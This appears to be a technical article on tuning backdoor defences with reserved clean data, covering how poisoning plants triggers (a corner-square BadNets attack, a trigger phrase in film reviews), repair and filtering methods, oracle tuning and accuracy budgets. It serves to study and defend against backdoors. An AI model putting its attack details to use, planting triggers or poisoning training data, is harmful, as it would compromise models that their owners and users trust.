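# Tuning backdoor defences on reserved clean data: what defenders can know, and what makes a comparison fair

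## What a backdoor defender can and cannot measure

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. It appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, and the model works as its owner expects on all other inputs. Attackers most often use data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to data that someone else will train on. They don't need access to developers' machines, because developers scrape much of that data from the web or download datasets and finished models from public repositories. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) cites a successful attack on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, that altered only 400 of 400 million training pairs. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can now also lead coding agents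 to run an attacker's code.

Researchers have proposed many defences, and nearly all have settings, such as how hard to push a suspect model away from what it learned, how much training data to set aside, or how odd an input must look before the system rejects it. In many papers, researchers choose these settings by trying several values on a reserved clean set, meaning trusted, correctly labelled examples kept out of training. Researchers disagree about whether a real defender could do the same, and much of the disagreement is about which quantities a defender can measure.

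### From poisoned images to a working backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Suppose an attacker controls a tenth of them, the rate that Sha, He and colleagues (2022) used in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. The attacker pastes a small bright square into the corner of 5,000 pictures of things other than airplanes and changes their labels to "airplane". Training then adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match the labels. The model learns to classify the 45,000 untouched pictures by features such as wings, wheels and fur. The altered pictures have little in common except the square, so the model learns to associate the square with "airplane". If someone later pastes the square onto a photograph of a truck, the model will classify it as an airplane.

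This is essentially BadNets, an attack from 2017. BadNets and another attack from the same year are still the most common test cases in the 183 defence papers that *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed. Later attacks are harder to see, so a defender cannot rely on looking for bright squares. Some slightly warp the whole image, and others imitate a reflection in glass. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct, so a person checking labels finds nothing wrong.

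Two numbers describe the result. Let *h* stand for whatever setting the defender is choosing, with *h* = 0 meaning no defence, and let *f*ₕ be the model that comes out. Write *x* for an ordinary input with true label *y*, φ(*x*) for the same input with the trigger added, and *t* for the attacker's target label. Then:

A(*h*) = Pr[ *f*ₕ(*x*) = *y* ]

S(*h*) = Pr[ *f*ₕ(φ(*x*)) = *t*, given that *y* ≠ *t* ]

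A(*h*) is the clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. S(*h*) is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, a thousand per class. If the model labels 9,200 of them correctly, clean accuracy is 92%. If adding the square makes the model label 8,910 of the 9,000 non-airplane images "airplane", the attack success rate is 99%. If a defence rejects suspicious inputs instead of changing the model, a rejected clean input counts against A(*h*), and a rejected triggered input does not count towards S(*h*).

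An attack success rate above zero does not prove that a backdoor is present, because a clean model also mistakes some inputs for the target class. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) trained a small language model to judge whether film reviews were positive, and poisoned some of the reviews with the phrase "tell me seriously". When the phrase was added to negative test reviews, the model classified 99.2% of them as positive. A model with the same training but no poison classified 9.9% of them as positive. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) therefore reports both measures for the backdoored model and for a matching clean one, on the same triggered samples.

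### Repair, filtering and screening

Repair starts from a trained model that the defender suspects. The defender may continue training it on clean data (fine-tuning), delete neurons that seem to serve the backdoor (pruning), or train it in reverse on suspect examples so that it loses what it learned from them (unlearning). Each method has a setting for repair strength, meaning how much the repair changes the model. In fine-tuning, this is typically the learning rate, the size of each training step. Sha and colleagues found that large learning rates break the link between trigger and target, while small ones preserve clean accuracy, so they built a schedule that moves back and forth between the two. On a BadNets model adapted to CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 94.5% to 22.1% in 100 passes through the data. Their schedule reduced it to 9.6% in three passes,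 with clean accuracy at 93.6%. Both runs used the same model and attack but set the learning rate differently.

To filter training data, the defender scores every example for how suspicious it looks and removes those beyond a chosen cutoff. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) examines one such score, which is how often the model's prediction stays the same when an image's pixel values are multiplied by 2, 3 and so on up to 12. A clean image tends to become unrecognisable as it brightens, whereas a strong trigger keeps forcing the target label. But bright triggers can vanish when pixel values hit their maximum, and dark objects can keep their shape at every multiplier, so any cutoff misclassifies some examples.

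The typical setting here is the share of the data to isolate. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) describes a method that isolates the examples the model fits most easily early in training and later unlearns them. In the comparison in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), this method isolates 1% of the data, while another defence labels a fixed 20% clean and 5% poisoned. Isolating more data catches more poison and lowers the attack success rate, but it also isolates more clean examples, and unlearning those lowers clean accuracy. The identified poison is the poisoned data the defender has found, and the unlearning rate is the step size the defender uses to push the model away from what it learned from suspect data. Other filters skip unlearning and, as *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) explains, split the dataset into suspect and benign parts and train a new model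 on the benign part alone.

Screening raises an alarm without changing the training data or the model. An input screen can blend each incoming image with several known clean images and feed the blends to the model, a method that *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web* (2023) lists among test-time defences. If the prediction hardly changes across the blends, something in the image is overriding its content. A model screen examines the trained classifier. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes one that needs a handful of clean images per class and a detection threshold, set at 0.05. Ten images per class were enough for a detection accuracy above 80%. The threshold is the setting in dispute, and a looser one catches more backdoors but produces more false alarms.

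### What the defender sees

A researcher who plants a backdoor for an experiment knows the trigger, the target label and which examples are poisoned, and usually has a clean copy of the data. A defender in the field has a suspect model or dataset and, with luck, a reserved clean set. Four quantities matter for tuning, and the defender can measure some of them better than others.

| Quantity | Can the defender measure it? | What the measurement requires |
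|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy, A(0): clean accuracy before any defence | Yes, as an estimate | A reserved clean set |
| Accuracy after repair, A(*h*) | Yes, as an estimate, for each setting tried | A reserved clean set |
| Reference accuracy: what the same model would have reached without poisoning | No | The same training run on unpoisoned data |
| Attack success rate, S(*h*) | No | The trigger and the target label |

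Critics often mention the last two rows in one breath, though they are separate gaps with separate consequences.

The reference accuracy is that of a model nobody has trained, so Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, a study of how benchmarks assess defences, construct one as a "twin". They repeat the training run with the same random seed and, in the ideal version, with every poisoned example replaced by its original. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the twin scored about two points higher than the poisoned model did before any defence. As the paper notes, building a twin requires knowing which examples the attacker poisoned, and a defender who knew that could delete them and retrain. A defender could instead train a separate clean model of the same design, but only with a full-sized clean dataset. Lukas and Kerschbaum define their defender's trusted data as too little to train an accurate model from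 scratch.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a partial substitute for full clean training, taking a few training steps from the public pretrained weights on a small clean set. Those steps recover the main directions in which clean training would have moved the weights, which is all the repair needs, but the defender cannot learn from them what accuracy full clean training would have reached.

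How far the starting accuracy falls below the reference depends on the attack. Attackers have a reason to keep the gap small, because a model that performs badly on ordinary inputs invites inspection or is never deployed. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) concludes that a poisoned model should therefore match a clean one on a validation set, and its backdoored ImageNet classifiers did. A defender who uses the starting accuracy in place of the reference cannot tell whether it is close or a couple of points too low.

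The defender's inability to measure the attack success rate is a more serious problem, because clean accuracy is a poor guide to it. Raghuram and colleagues took their backdoored film-review model, which had a clean accuracy of 90.6% and an attack success rate of 99.2%, and tried to repair it by further training on clean Yelp or Amazon reviews. Training on 20,000 Yelp reviews reduced clean accuracy to 89.6% and attack success to 86.4%. With 20,000 Amazon reviews the figures were about 90% and 72.4%, and with 100,000 Yelp reviews they were 88.5% and 52.9%. A defender comparing the three repairs on clean film reviews would have seen accuracy differ by about one and a half points, while attack success differed by more than thirty. The repair with the lowest clean accuracy also had the lowest attack success rate.

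A defender can sometimes guess the trigger and measure how well the guess works. Using the training text, Raghuram and colleagues ranked words by how much more often they appeared in one class than in the other, inserted the top candidates into reviews from the other class, and checked whether the model's answers flipped. For a single-word trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, the real trigger stood out clearly. Guessing is less dependable with images. Lukas and Kerschbaum report that trigger-reconstruction methods often detect a backdoor in larger models but fail to recover the exact pattern needed for repair. If a guessed trigger doesn't activate anything, the defender can't tell whether the model is clean or the guess is wrong.

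Without the reference accuracy, a defender does not know how much the poisoning reduced accuracy or what final accuracy to aim for. The defender can still track losses from the starting accuracy, A(0), and set an accuracy budget, which is the largest acceptable loss. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* stops pruning once clean accuracy drops by more than 5%, and *Universal Backdoor Attacks* uses a cutoff of 2%. The defender also cannot tell whether the repair has worked without S(*h*).

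Researchers can see S(*h*) for every *h* in their own experiments, so they can easily use it to choose settings. Choosing settings based on the attack success rate or test results is called oracle tuning. Xu and colleagues point out that BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, sets the threshold of one pruning defence using the attack success rate on the test set. Knowledge of the attack can also influence settings less directly. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fixes one parameter at 0.8 for most attacks, at 0.4 for an attack called Refool, and at 0.2 for four other named attacks. A defender who does not know which attack is present cannot tell which of these values to use.

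### The dispute over the reserved clean set

Researchers who tune on a reserved clean set regard it as an ordinary resource. Lukas and Kerschbaum call the availability of limited trustworthy data "a realistic and often-made assumption" because some sources are more reliable than others, such as platforms that restrict who can post. Abad and colleagues call a clean holdout set "a standard assumption in the literature", useful for measuring clean accuracy and as a reference for spotting anomalies. They object to defences that need clean *training* data, which they consider unrealistic when models circulate through public repositories; fresh samples of the same kind would do instead.

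Critics reply that tuning on a reserved clean set assumes knowledge a defender lacks. Some say the set does not exist in the cases that matter. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) assumes the defender has no independent clean data, and *DHBE* (2023) cites privacy and the cost of collection as reasons why there may be none. Pal and colleagues add that a realistic user should not have to set a detection threshold by hand, either by rule of thumb or by knowing how much of the data is poisoned. Raghuram and colleagues accept the use of a small clean dataset for repair but are concerned about how authors choose their settings. They note that participants in some competitions can tune on known poisoned models built with the same or similar attacks as the test cases, which they describe as arguably "a *supervised defense* scenario".

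## Getting a reserved clean set and dividing it

The two sides of this dispute often have different defenders in mind. A company that trains on scraped images has the whole training set but can't be sure that any given picture in it is clean. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* assumes this kind of defender, as do many other defences that act before or during training. Someone who downloads a finished model may not have access to the training data but can collect and label new pictures.

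This is why Abad and colleagues can reject the demand for clean training data as unrealistic and still assume a clean holdout under every threat model they describe, from full system access to queries alone. The distinction makes sense for someone who downloads a model, but researchers don't always keep to it. *Trap and Replace* (2022) uses "clean holdout set" to mean the clean training data for the defence's second stage. Readers therefore still have to check where the images in a "holdout" set came from and whether the defence trains on them.

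### Where trusted data come from

Getting a reserved clean set is easy for a defender who can collect samples from a trusted source. It is hard when all the data was scraped or came from unknown vendors, because the defender then has to pick clean examples out of the suspect data.

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can do this by eye. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 100 images poisoned by a different attack. They hired 48 inspectors from three professional labelling companies and assigned three to each set. The inspectors saw every image with its label and judged whether it was clean. They missed about 11% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed both picture and label, but more than 86% when the attacker had changed only the picture. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

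At those rates, inspecting a set of 900 clean and 100 poisoned images leaves about 818 clean ones. If the poisoned images have wrong labels, about 11 of them also remain, making up 1.3% of the remaining set. If their labels are correct, about 86 remain, or 9.5%, which is barely below the original 10%. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels across, so inspectors might do better with larger ones, which the study didn't test.

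Even 1.3% may be too much. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced I-BAU, a repair method that searches for a trigger-like pattern and trains the model to ignore it. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng and colleagues gave I-BAU 1,000 clean traffic-sign images, and attack success fell from 97.4% to 12.6%. When eight of the 1,000 images (0.8%) were poisoned, attack success after the repair was 81.8%.

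*META-SIFT* is also the name of a program that picks out clean images automatically. It divides the suspect data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. The idea is that poisoned examples don't fit the patterns in clean ones. In its developers' tests, every image it selected was clean under a wide range of attacks. Abad and colleagues ran it with default settings on two datasets. On ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, attack success stayed at or below 1% and clean accuracy was roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, average clean accuracy was below 13%. A defender who relies on the program therefore needs an independent way to check the outcome.

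Checking by hand also takes more work as datasets grow. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum worked with an ImageNet dataset of 6,000 classes and 7.8 million images. They point out that validating just 1% of it means inspecting more than 78,000 images. At ten seconds an image, that would take one person about 217 hours, or more than five working weeks.

### How much clean data a repair needs

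*Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi, 2023) assumes one image per class, or ten images for CIFAR-10. The I-BAU experiments use as few as 100 images. According to *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), earlier repair methods need 1% to 5% of the training data, with labels, which is 500 to 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

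The effect of having less clean data depends on the method. Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 84.9% and an attack success rate of almost 100%. With 2,500, 500 and 100 clean images, I-BAU reduced clean accuracy to 82.2%, 80.1% and 76.9%, and attack success to between 4% and 7% each time. Having less clean data therefore lowered accuracy but had little effect on backdoor removal. After Neural Cleanse, an older method that reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it, attack success was 6.5% with 2,500 images, 25.7% with 500 and 99.9% with 100. Clean accuracy with 100 images was 84.1%, so a defender who looked only at clean accuracy would have preferred Neural Cleanse to I-BAU, even though it had left the backdoor intact. In tests of *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) against three attacks, attack success fell by nearly the same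 amount across clean sets of different sizes.

Larger datasets can require much more clean data. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* gave each defence 1% of the clean ImageNet-1K data, about 12,800 images, and stopped any repair that lowered clean accuracy by more than two points. Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate of the weakest backdoor from 80.1% to 70.3% and hardly affected the stronger ones. Fine-tuning needed about 40% of the clean dataset, or 512,466 images, to remove even the weakest backdoor completely. Checking those images at ten seconds each would take one person about 36 working weeks.

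This figure comes from using plain fine-tuning against one unusual backdoor, which can make the model classify an image as any of the 1,000 classes. Removing other backdoors, or using other repair methods, may take far less clean data. Still, the figure is evidence against treating 1% as a safe rule of thumb at every scale. A defender who had half a million verified photographs might also prefer to train a new model on them.

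### Defences without labels or without data

Pang and colleagues' method needs no labels. They copy the suspect model, reset a random share of the copy's weights, from 1% in the early layers to 27% in the last large blocks, and train the copy to reproduce the original's outputs on clean, unlabelled images. None of these images contains the trigger, so the backdoor stays inactive and the copy has little chance to learn it. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, average attack success across six attacks fell from 97.2% to 3.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. These results are about as good as those of repairs that used labels.

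The images need not show the same classes, but the repair works less well when they are a poor match. When the researchers repaired CIFAR-10 models with pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of other everyday objects, average attack success was 15.3%, and one attack still worked 61.8% of the time. With traffic signs, average attack success was 18.0% and clean accuracy dropped to 82.6%. Defenders therefore need fresh data of the right kind, even when they don't need labels.

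Unlabelled images are enough to run this repair, but Pang and colleagues used more than that to design it. They describe the share of weights to reset in each layer as "tuned", and they compare three ways of spreading the resets. Resetting more of the early layers gave 86.3% clean accuracy and 2.1% attack success, while resetting more of the late layers gave 91.6% and 3.7%. Measuring clean accuracy requires labelled images, and measuring attack success requires the trigger. A defender with only unlabelled images has neither, so has to adopt the published ratios. The paper also cites evidence that the neurons behind a backdoor sit in different layers depending on the network and the dataset, which is a reason to doubt that one set of ratios suits every model.

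Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, use no data at all. A channel is a unit in an image network that responds to a particular pattern. From the weights alone, they calculate a score for how strongly a small change in the input could alter each channel's output. A trigger is a small change with a large effect, so they prune the channels in layer *l* whose score exceeds

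*m*ₗ + *u* × *s*ₗ

where *m*ₗ is the average score in the layer, *s*ₗ is the standard deviation and *u* is the only setting. They describe the method as robust to the choice of *u*. A defender without data can't confirm this for the model at hand, because measuring what any value of *u* does to clean accuracy takes clean images.

Hashemifar and colleagues use a threshold of the same form, with a different score that they calculate from ten clean images. Their repair reduced average attack success from 99.9% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.1%. To set the multiplier, they plotted clean test accuracy and attack success for a range of values. A value of 3 worked best against one attack but poorly against others, and they recommend a value between 3 and 4. They repaired the model with ten images but chose the multiplier using a labelled test set and the attackers' triggers, which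 is oracle tuning. A defender with only ten images couldn't tune the multiplier this way, because each misclassified image would change the measured accuracy by ten percentage points.

This practice is common. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had estimated most of the settings in the defences they re-implemented by experiment, with no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar case. A defender without labels can still use a fixed setting from someone else's experiments. But the claim that the defence needs no clean labels is then true only of running it, because somebody had labels when choosing the setting. The defender is also trusting that the setting will suit the new case.

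Defenders can use unlabelled images to put an upper limit on the accuracy lost in a repair. Suppose the repaired model and the original give different answers on 3% of the images. Accuracy on the whole set can't have fallen by more than three percentage points, because every newly wrong answer is also a changed answer. The loss may be much smaller, since some changes correct earlier mistakes. The check gives no information about the backdoor.

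### Repair, tuning and test parts

A defender can use clean images to fit the repair, choose its settings and estimate the final model's accuracy, but each use needs separate images. A network with millions of parameters can memorise 500 images, so after enough fine-tuning it will label nearly all of them correctly even if its accuracy on other images has fallen. If the defender also scores settings on those 500 images, a repair that badly damages the model can score as well as a careful one.

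The ten-image experiments suggest how large the gap can be. Hashemifar and colleagues also tested Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes one copy of the model and uses it to guide the repair of another. With ten clean images, average test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 73.8%. A defender who checked accuracy only on the ten images used for the repair could easily have seen no loss.

Splitting a small set leaves few images for each use. A defender with 500 images who uses half for repair and half for tuning has only 250 for each, before setting any aside for a final test. Cross-validation reduces this problem. The defender divides the images into five parts, repairs the model on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for scoring. This takes five repairs for every setting tried. After choosing a setting, the defender runs the repair once more on all the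 images.

The choice of method also affects how many clean images are left for tuning and testing. Pruning based on the weights alone leaves all of them. With the copying method of Pang and colleagues, the defender can use unlabelled images, which are easy to get, for the repair and save the labelled ones for measuring accuracy.

Because of how benchmarks are packaged, researchers can also end up giving the defender clean data that match the scoring images more closely than a real defender's data usually would. CIFAR-10 comes as a training file and a test file. In the I-BAU experiments and those of Pang and colleagues, the researchers poisoned the training file and split the test file, giving 5,000 images to the defender and keeping the other 5,000 for scoring. The defender's images are new to the model, and although none of them are used for scoring, they come from the same pool as the scoring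 images, with the same labelling rules and mix of classes.

The effect is clear on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, where the backdoored models of Pang and colleagues had an average clean accuracy of 97.9%. Five of the six rival methods raised this to about 99.7% or more using 2,500 labelled images from the test file. The models probably improved because of the new labelled data, and an unpoisoned model would probably have improved too. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar rise with I-BAU and link it to the 5,000 clean samples available to the defender. On CIFAR-10 the same arrangement produced no such gain, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points on average, so the inflation varies with the dataset. Researchers can avoid it by taking the defender's images out of the training file before they poison it, and keeping the whole test file for the final score.

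### How precise the measurements are

Even a properly separated tuning set gives only an estimate of clean accuracy. If the true accuracy is *p* and the defender measures it on *n* images, the 95% interval extends on either side by about

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The formula assumes that the images are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, with correct labels and no remaining poisoned images. For a model with 93% accuracy, the interval is about 5 points either way with 100 images, 2.2 with 500 and 1.0 with 2,500. Most of the accuracy losses that researchers report for good repairs would fall within the interval for 500 images.

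Fortunately, the defender's main question is usually whether the repair made the model worse, and for that the defender can run the same images through both models. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. Let *b* be the share of images that only the original model gets right, and *c* the share that only the repaired model gets right. The estimated loss is *b* − *c*, and its 95% interval extends on either side by about

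1.96 × √( (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n* )

Suppose the original model gets 465 of 500 images right, and the repair spoils ten of those answers but corrects five others. The estimated loss is one point, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. If the defender had measured the two models on separate sets of 500, the margin would have been 3.3 points. With 2,500 shared images and the same rates, the margin is 0.7 points, and the defender can be fairly confident that the loss is real. Testing both models on the same images helps less when a repair changes many answers. If exactly one model is right on 10% of the images instead of 3%, the margin for 500 shared images is 2.8 points.

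Trying many settings also biases the selected setting's score upward. If 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 93%, their measured scores will scatter around 93%, and the defender will pick the highest, which is probably highest by luck. If the 20 errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest score would on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, which is 2.1 points with 500 images. In practice the defender scores all the settings on the same images, so part of the error is common to all of them and doesn't affect which one is picked. If any two settings differ in correctness on 3% of the images, the highest score is on average about one point too high. The table applies the same assumptions to other sizes.

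| Tuning images | 95% interval for one model at 93% | 95% interval for a one-point loss, same images | Average inflation of the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±3.2 points | ±2.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 500 | ±2.2 points | ±1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 2,500 | ±1.0 point | ±0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 5,000 | ±0.7 points | ±0.5 points | 0.3 points |

In this example, choosing the top-scoring setting does not harm clean accuracy, because all 20 settings are equally good. But the winning score is biased upwards, so a repair that lowers clean accuracy by two points can appear to lower it by only one, and a defender who trusts the score may accept a repair that exceeds the limit on accuracy loss. The defender can avoid this by scoring the winner once on the test part, which had no influence on the choice. That score still has ordinary sampling error, but the search does not inflate it. If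 the defender then tries more settings because the result is disappointing, the test part becomes tuning data and the bias returns.

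## Choosing how strongly to repair a model

A defender can measure clean accuracy, A(*h*), at every repair strength *h*, but not the attack success rate, S(*h*), which the repair is meant to reduce. Choosing the setting with the highest clean accuracy, as people do when they tune an ordinary classifier, tends to select the weakest repair available.

### Why the highest clean accuracy is a poor target

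A backdoored model already works well on ordinary inputs, because the attacker needs it to. Most repairs change weights that ordinary inputs also depend on, and the defender has much less clean data than the original training run used, so repair usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Doing nothing (*h* = 0) therefore often scores best on the reserved clean data. If that isn't one of the options, the best score often goes to the repair that changes the model least.

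Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, compared nine repairs on a CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor called Blended, whose trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image. Before repair, the model had a clean accuracy of 93.5% and an attack success rate of 99.9%. The five repairs with the highest clean accuracy all left attack success at 85% or more. Neural Cleanse ranked first for clean accuracy, but it left both figures unchanged, most likely because it found no trigger and changed nothing. Only the researchers' own repair removed the backdoor, reducing attack success to 2.6%, and it ranked sixth for clean accuracy, at 91.6%.

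In their method, the defender finds the neurons that seem most involved in the backdoor, sets many of their weights to zero, and then fine-tunes the model on clean images (2,500 in this case). For four of the attacks, the researchers also report results before fine-tuning, when attack success was zero and clean accuracy was only 81% to 83%. Fine-tuning restores most of the lost accuracy but also brings back a little of the backdoor. How much of each returns depends on the learning rate, so they tried four rates against eight attacks. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, in per cent, for the average and for three of the attacks. "Low frequency" uses a smooth trigger without fine detail, and "Input-aware" generates a different trigger for each image.

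| Fine-tuning rate | Average of eight attacks | Blended | Low frequency | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 91.3 / 97.3 | 93.5 / 99.9 | 93.2 / 99.3 | 90.7 / 98.3 |
| 0.0001 | 91.8 / 15.4 | 92.9 / 29.3 | 92.8 / 37.0 | 91.5 / 0.6 |
| 0.001 | 92.5 / 7.1 | 92.9 / 15.2 | 92.9 / 12.0 | 93.2 / 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 91.7 / 2.2 | 91.6 / 2.6 | 91.2 / 2.6 | 93.1 / 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 79.4 / 6.7 | 74.8 / 0.6 | 79.4 / 3.5 | 88.7 / 3.0 |

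A rate of 0.001 gave the best average clean accuracy but left four attacks working on 9% to 15% of triggered inputs. A rate of 0.01 reduced every attack's success rate to about 5% or less, and average accuracy was 0.8 points lower. At 0.1 the model lost about 12 points of accuracy on average, and one attack still succeeded 32.9% of the time.

Tuning for clean accuracy alone would have failed on four of the eight models, including the Blended and low-frequency ones, because removing the backdoor lowered their accuracy. A defender who picked the option with the highest clean accuracy for each attack would have left these four unrepaired, and average attack success would have been 51%. The other four models became more accurate after repair, so the defender would have repaired them and reduced attack success to below 5%.

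### The accuracy budget

The usual alternative is to set an accuracy budget, δ, and apply the strongest repair that stays within it:

maximise *h* subject to A(0) − A(*h*) ≤ δ

The defender measures the starting accuracy, then strengthens the repair step by step, measuring again each time, and chooses the last setting before the loss exceeds δ. Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, works roughly like this. The defender removes the neurons that respond least to clean images until accuracy drops significantly, then fine-tunes. Lukas and Kerschbaum set δ at two percentage points, so they stop repairing a model that starts at 95% if its accuracy falls below 93%. They knew of no other backdoor defence paper that stated a maximum acceptable loss.

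The rule assumes that a stronger repair removes more of the backdoor, which the defender cannot check on the suspect model. The next table shows how well several rules would have done on the eight attacks in Lin and colleagues' learning-rate experiment, where the researchers knew the triggers. It counts a higher learning rate as a stronger repair.

| How the defender picks the rate for each attack | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success |
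|---|---|---|
| Highest clean accuracy, with no repair as an option | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Highest clean accuracy among the four repairs | 92.5% | 9.6% |
| Highest rate within a one-point budget | 92.3% | 6.6% |
| Highest rate within a two-point budget | 91.2% | 2.3% |
| Highest rate within a five-point budget | 90.4% | 2.4% |

The two-point budget does nearly as well as using 0.01 throughout, the rate the researchers recommend after seeing the attack success rates, and a defender could have applied the budget using clean images alone. This is good evidence for the rule, but the margin was thin. At 0.01, the repair lowered clean accuracy by 1.86 points on the Blended model and 1.99 on the low-frequency one. With a budget of 1.8 points, the defender would have gone back to 0.001 for both and left attack success at 15% and 12%. Both accuracy losses are within 0.2 points of either budget, a difference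 well within the sampling error of a 500-image tuning set.

The rule can also select a repair that is too strong. On the Input-aware model, accuracy rose from 90.7% to about 93% at the middle rates, then fell to 88.7% at 0.1, which is 1.97 points below the start. A two-point budget therefore selects 0.1, although 0.01 gives both higher accuracy and lower attack success. The defender can avoid this by measuring the loss from the highest accuracy seen so far, including the starting accuracy. With this change, a two-point budget selects 0.01 for all eight attacks.

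Staying within a budget limits the damage to clean accuracy but doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. Lukas and Kerschbaum applied several repairs to the same BadNets model, each with 500 clean images and a two-point budget. Attack success was 3% after their own repair, which keeps a copy of the model accurate while pushing its internal representations away from the original's. It was 13% after fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights, 69% after fine-pruning and 98% after Neural Attention Distillation. A defender with only clean images would have had no reason to reject any of these models.

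### Accuracy floors that end a diagnosis

Some methods deliberately reduce clean accuracy to a preset floor, often 10% or 20%. The floor determines when to stop this reduction, not how much accuracy the repaired model may lose. Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, describe one such method, which they call unlearning and relearning. By default, it uses clean images equal in number to 1% of the training set. Their worked example is another CIFAR-10 model with the Blended backdoor.

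1. The defender saves the model's weights. The final layer has ten neurons, one for each class, and each neuron has 512 incoming weights and a bias.
2. The defender trains the model in reverse on the clean images. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Here the defender moves them the other way, so *w* becomes *w* + η∇L, where L is the loss and η is the step size. This continues until accuracy on the clean images falls below the floor of 20%.
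3. The defender measures how far each final-layer neuron's weights have moved and compares this with the typical movement across the layer. Neurons with a score above 3.5 count as suspicious. In the example, neuron 0 scored 23.2 and neuron 6 scored 12.4. Neuron 0 belongs to the attacker's target class.
4. The defender throws away the damaged model and reloads the saved weights.
5. The defender gives the suspicious neurons new random weights and trains the whole model normally on the clean images, using the loss L + α Σ cos(*w*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ°). Here *w*ᵢ are the current weights of suspicious neuron *i* and *w*ᵢ° are its original ones. The added term is largest when the two sets point in the same direction, so it discourages a neuron from returning to its old weights. The number α sets how much this matters.

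Reverse training on clean images can expose a backdoor because strengthening the backdoor is an easy way to make the model wrong. If an ordinary picture of a truck activates the neurons that lead to "airplane", the loss goes up. As supporting evidence, Lin and colleagues found that neurons that changed a lot during reverse training on clean images also tended to change a lot during reverse training on poisoned ones. Their own repair uses the same diagnostic step, with a floor of 10%.

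The defender uses the floor to judge when the model has changed enough for the suspicious neurons to stand out. The floor is unrelated to how much accuracy a user can tolerate, because nobody uses the model that reaches it. In the worked example, test accuracy was 28.0% after one pass through the clean images and 4.2% after two, which is worse than guessing. Measured accuracy on the clean images was still 46.6% for the second pass, probably because it was averaged over the whole pass while the model was getting worse.

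Once the defender had reloaded the weights, three passes of relearning gave a test accuracy of 89.3% and an attack success rate of 28.1%, and eight passes gave 90.4% and 0.5%. In the main comparison, the repaired Blended model ended 1.6 points below its starting accuracy, so it would have met a two-point budget even though the diagnosis used a model that got almost everything wrong. Both measures improved between the third and eighth passes, so a defender who chose between those two points by clean accuracy would have chosen correctly.

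The relearning settings, mainly the learning rate and α, are the ones that need a budget. Min and colleagues used different values for different datasets and networks. Some attacks partly survived on their second network, and they report that a higher learning rate removed what was left with little effect on accuracy. They could detect the surviving attacks because they had the triggers. On CIFAR-10, a defender without the triggers but with a two-point accuracy budget would still have had room to raise the rate for two of the three attacks they name. For the third, Blended, the repair had already lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, so the defender would have needed a weaker repair to stay within the budget.

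To limit the damage from a repair, it is better to cap the loss in accuracy than to set a fixed minimum accuracy. Min and colleagues ran fine-pruning, one of their comparison methods, until clean accuracy fell below 80%. This rule allows a model that starts at 93% to lose 13 points during pruning. Their models for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, mostly started at around 56%, so they were already below 80% before pruning began.

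### Cutoffs of 2% and 5%

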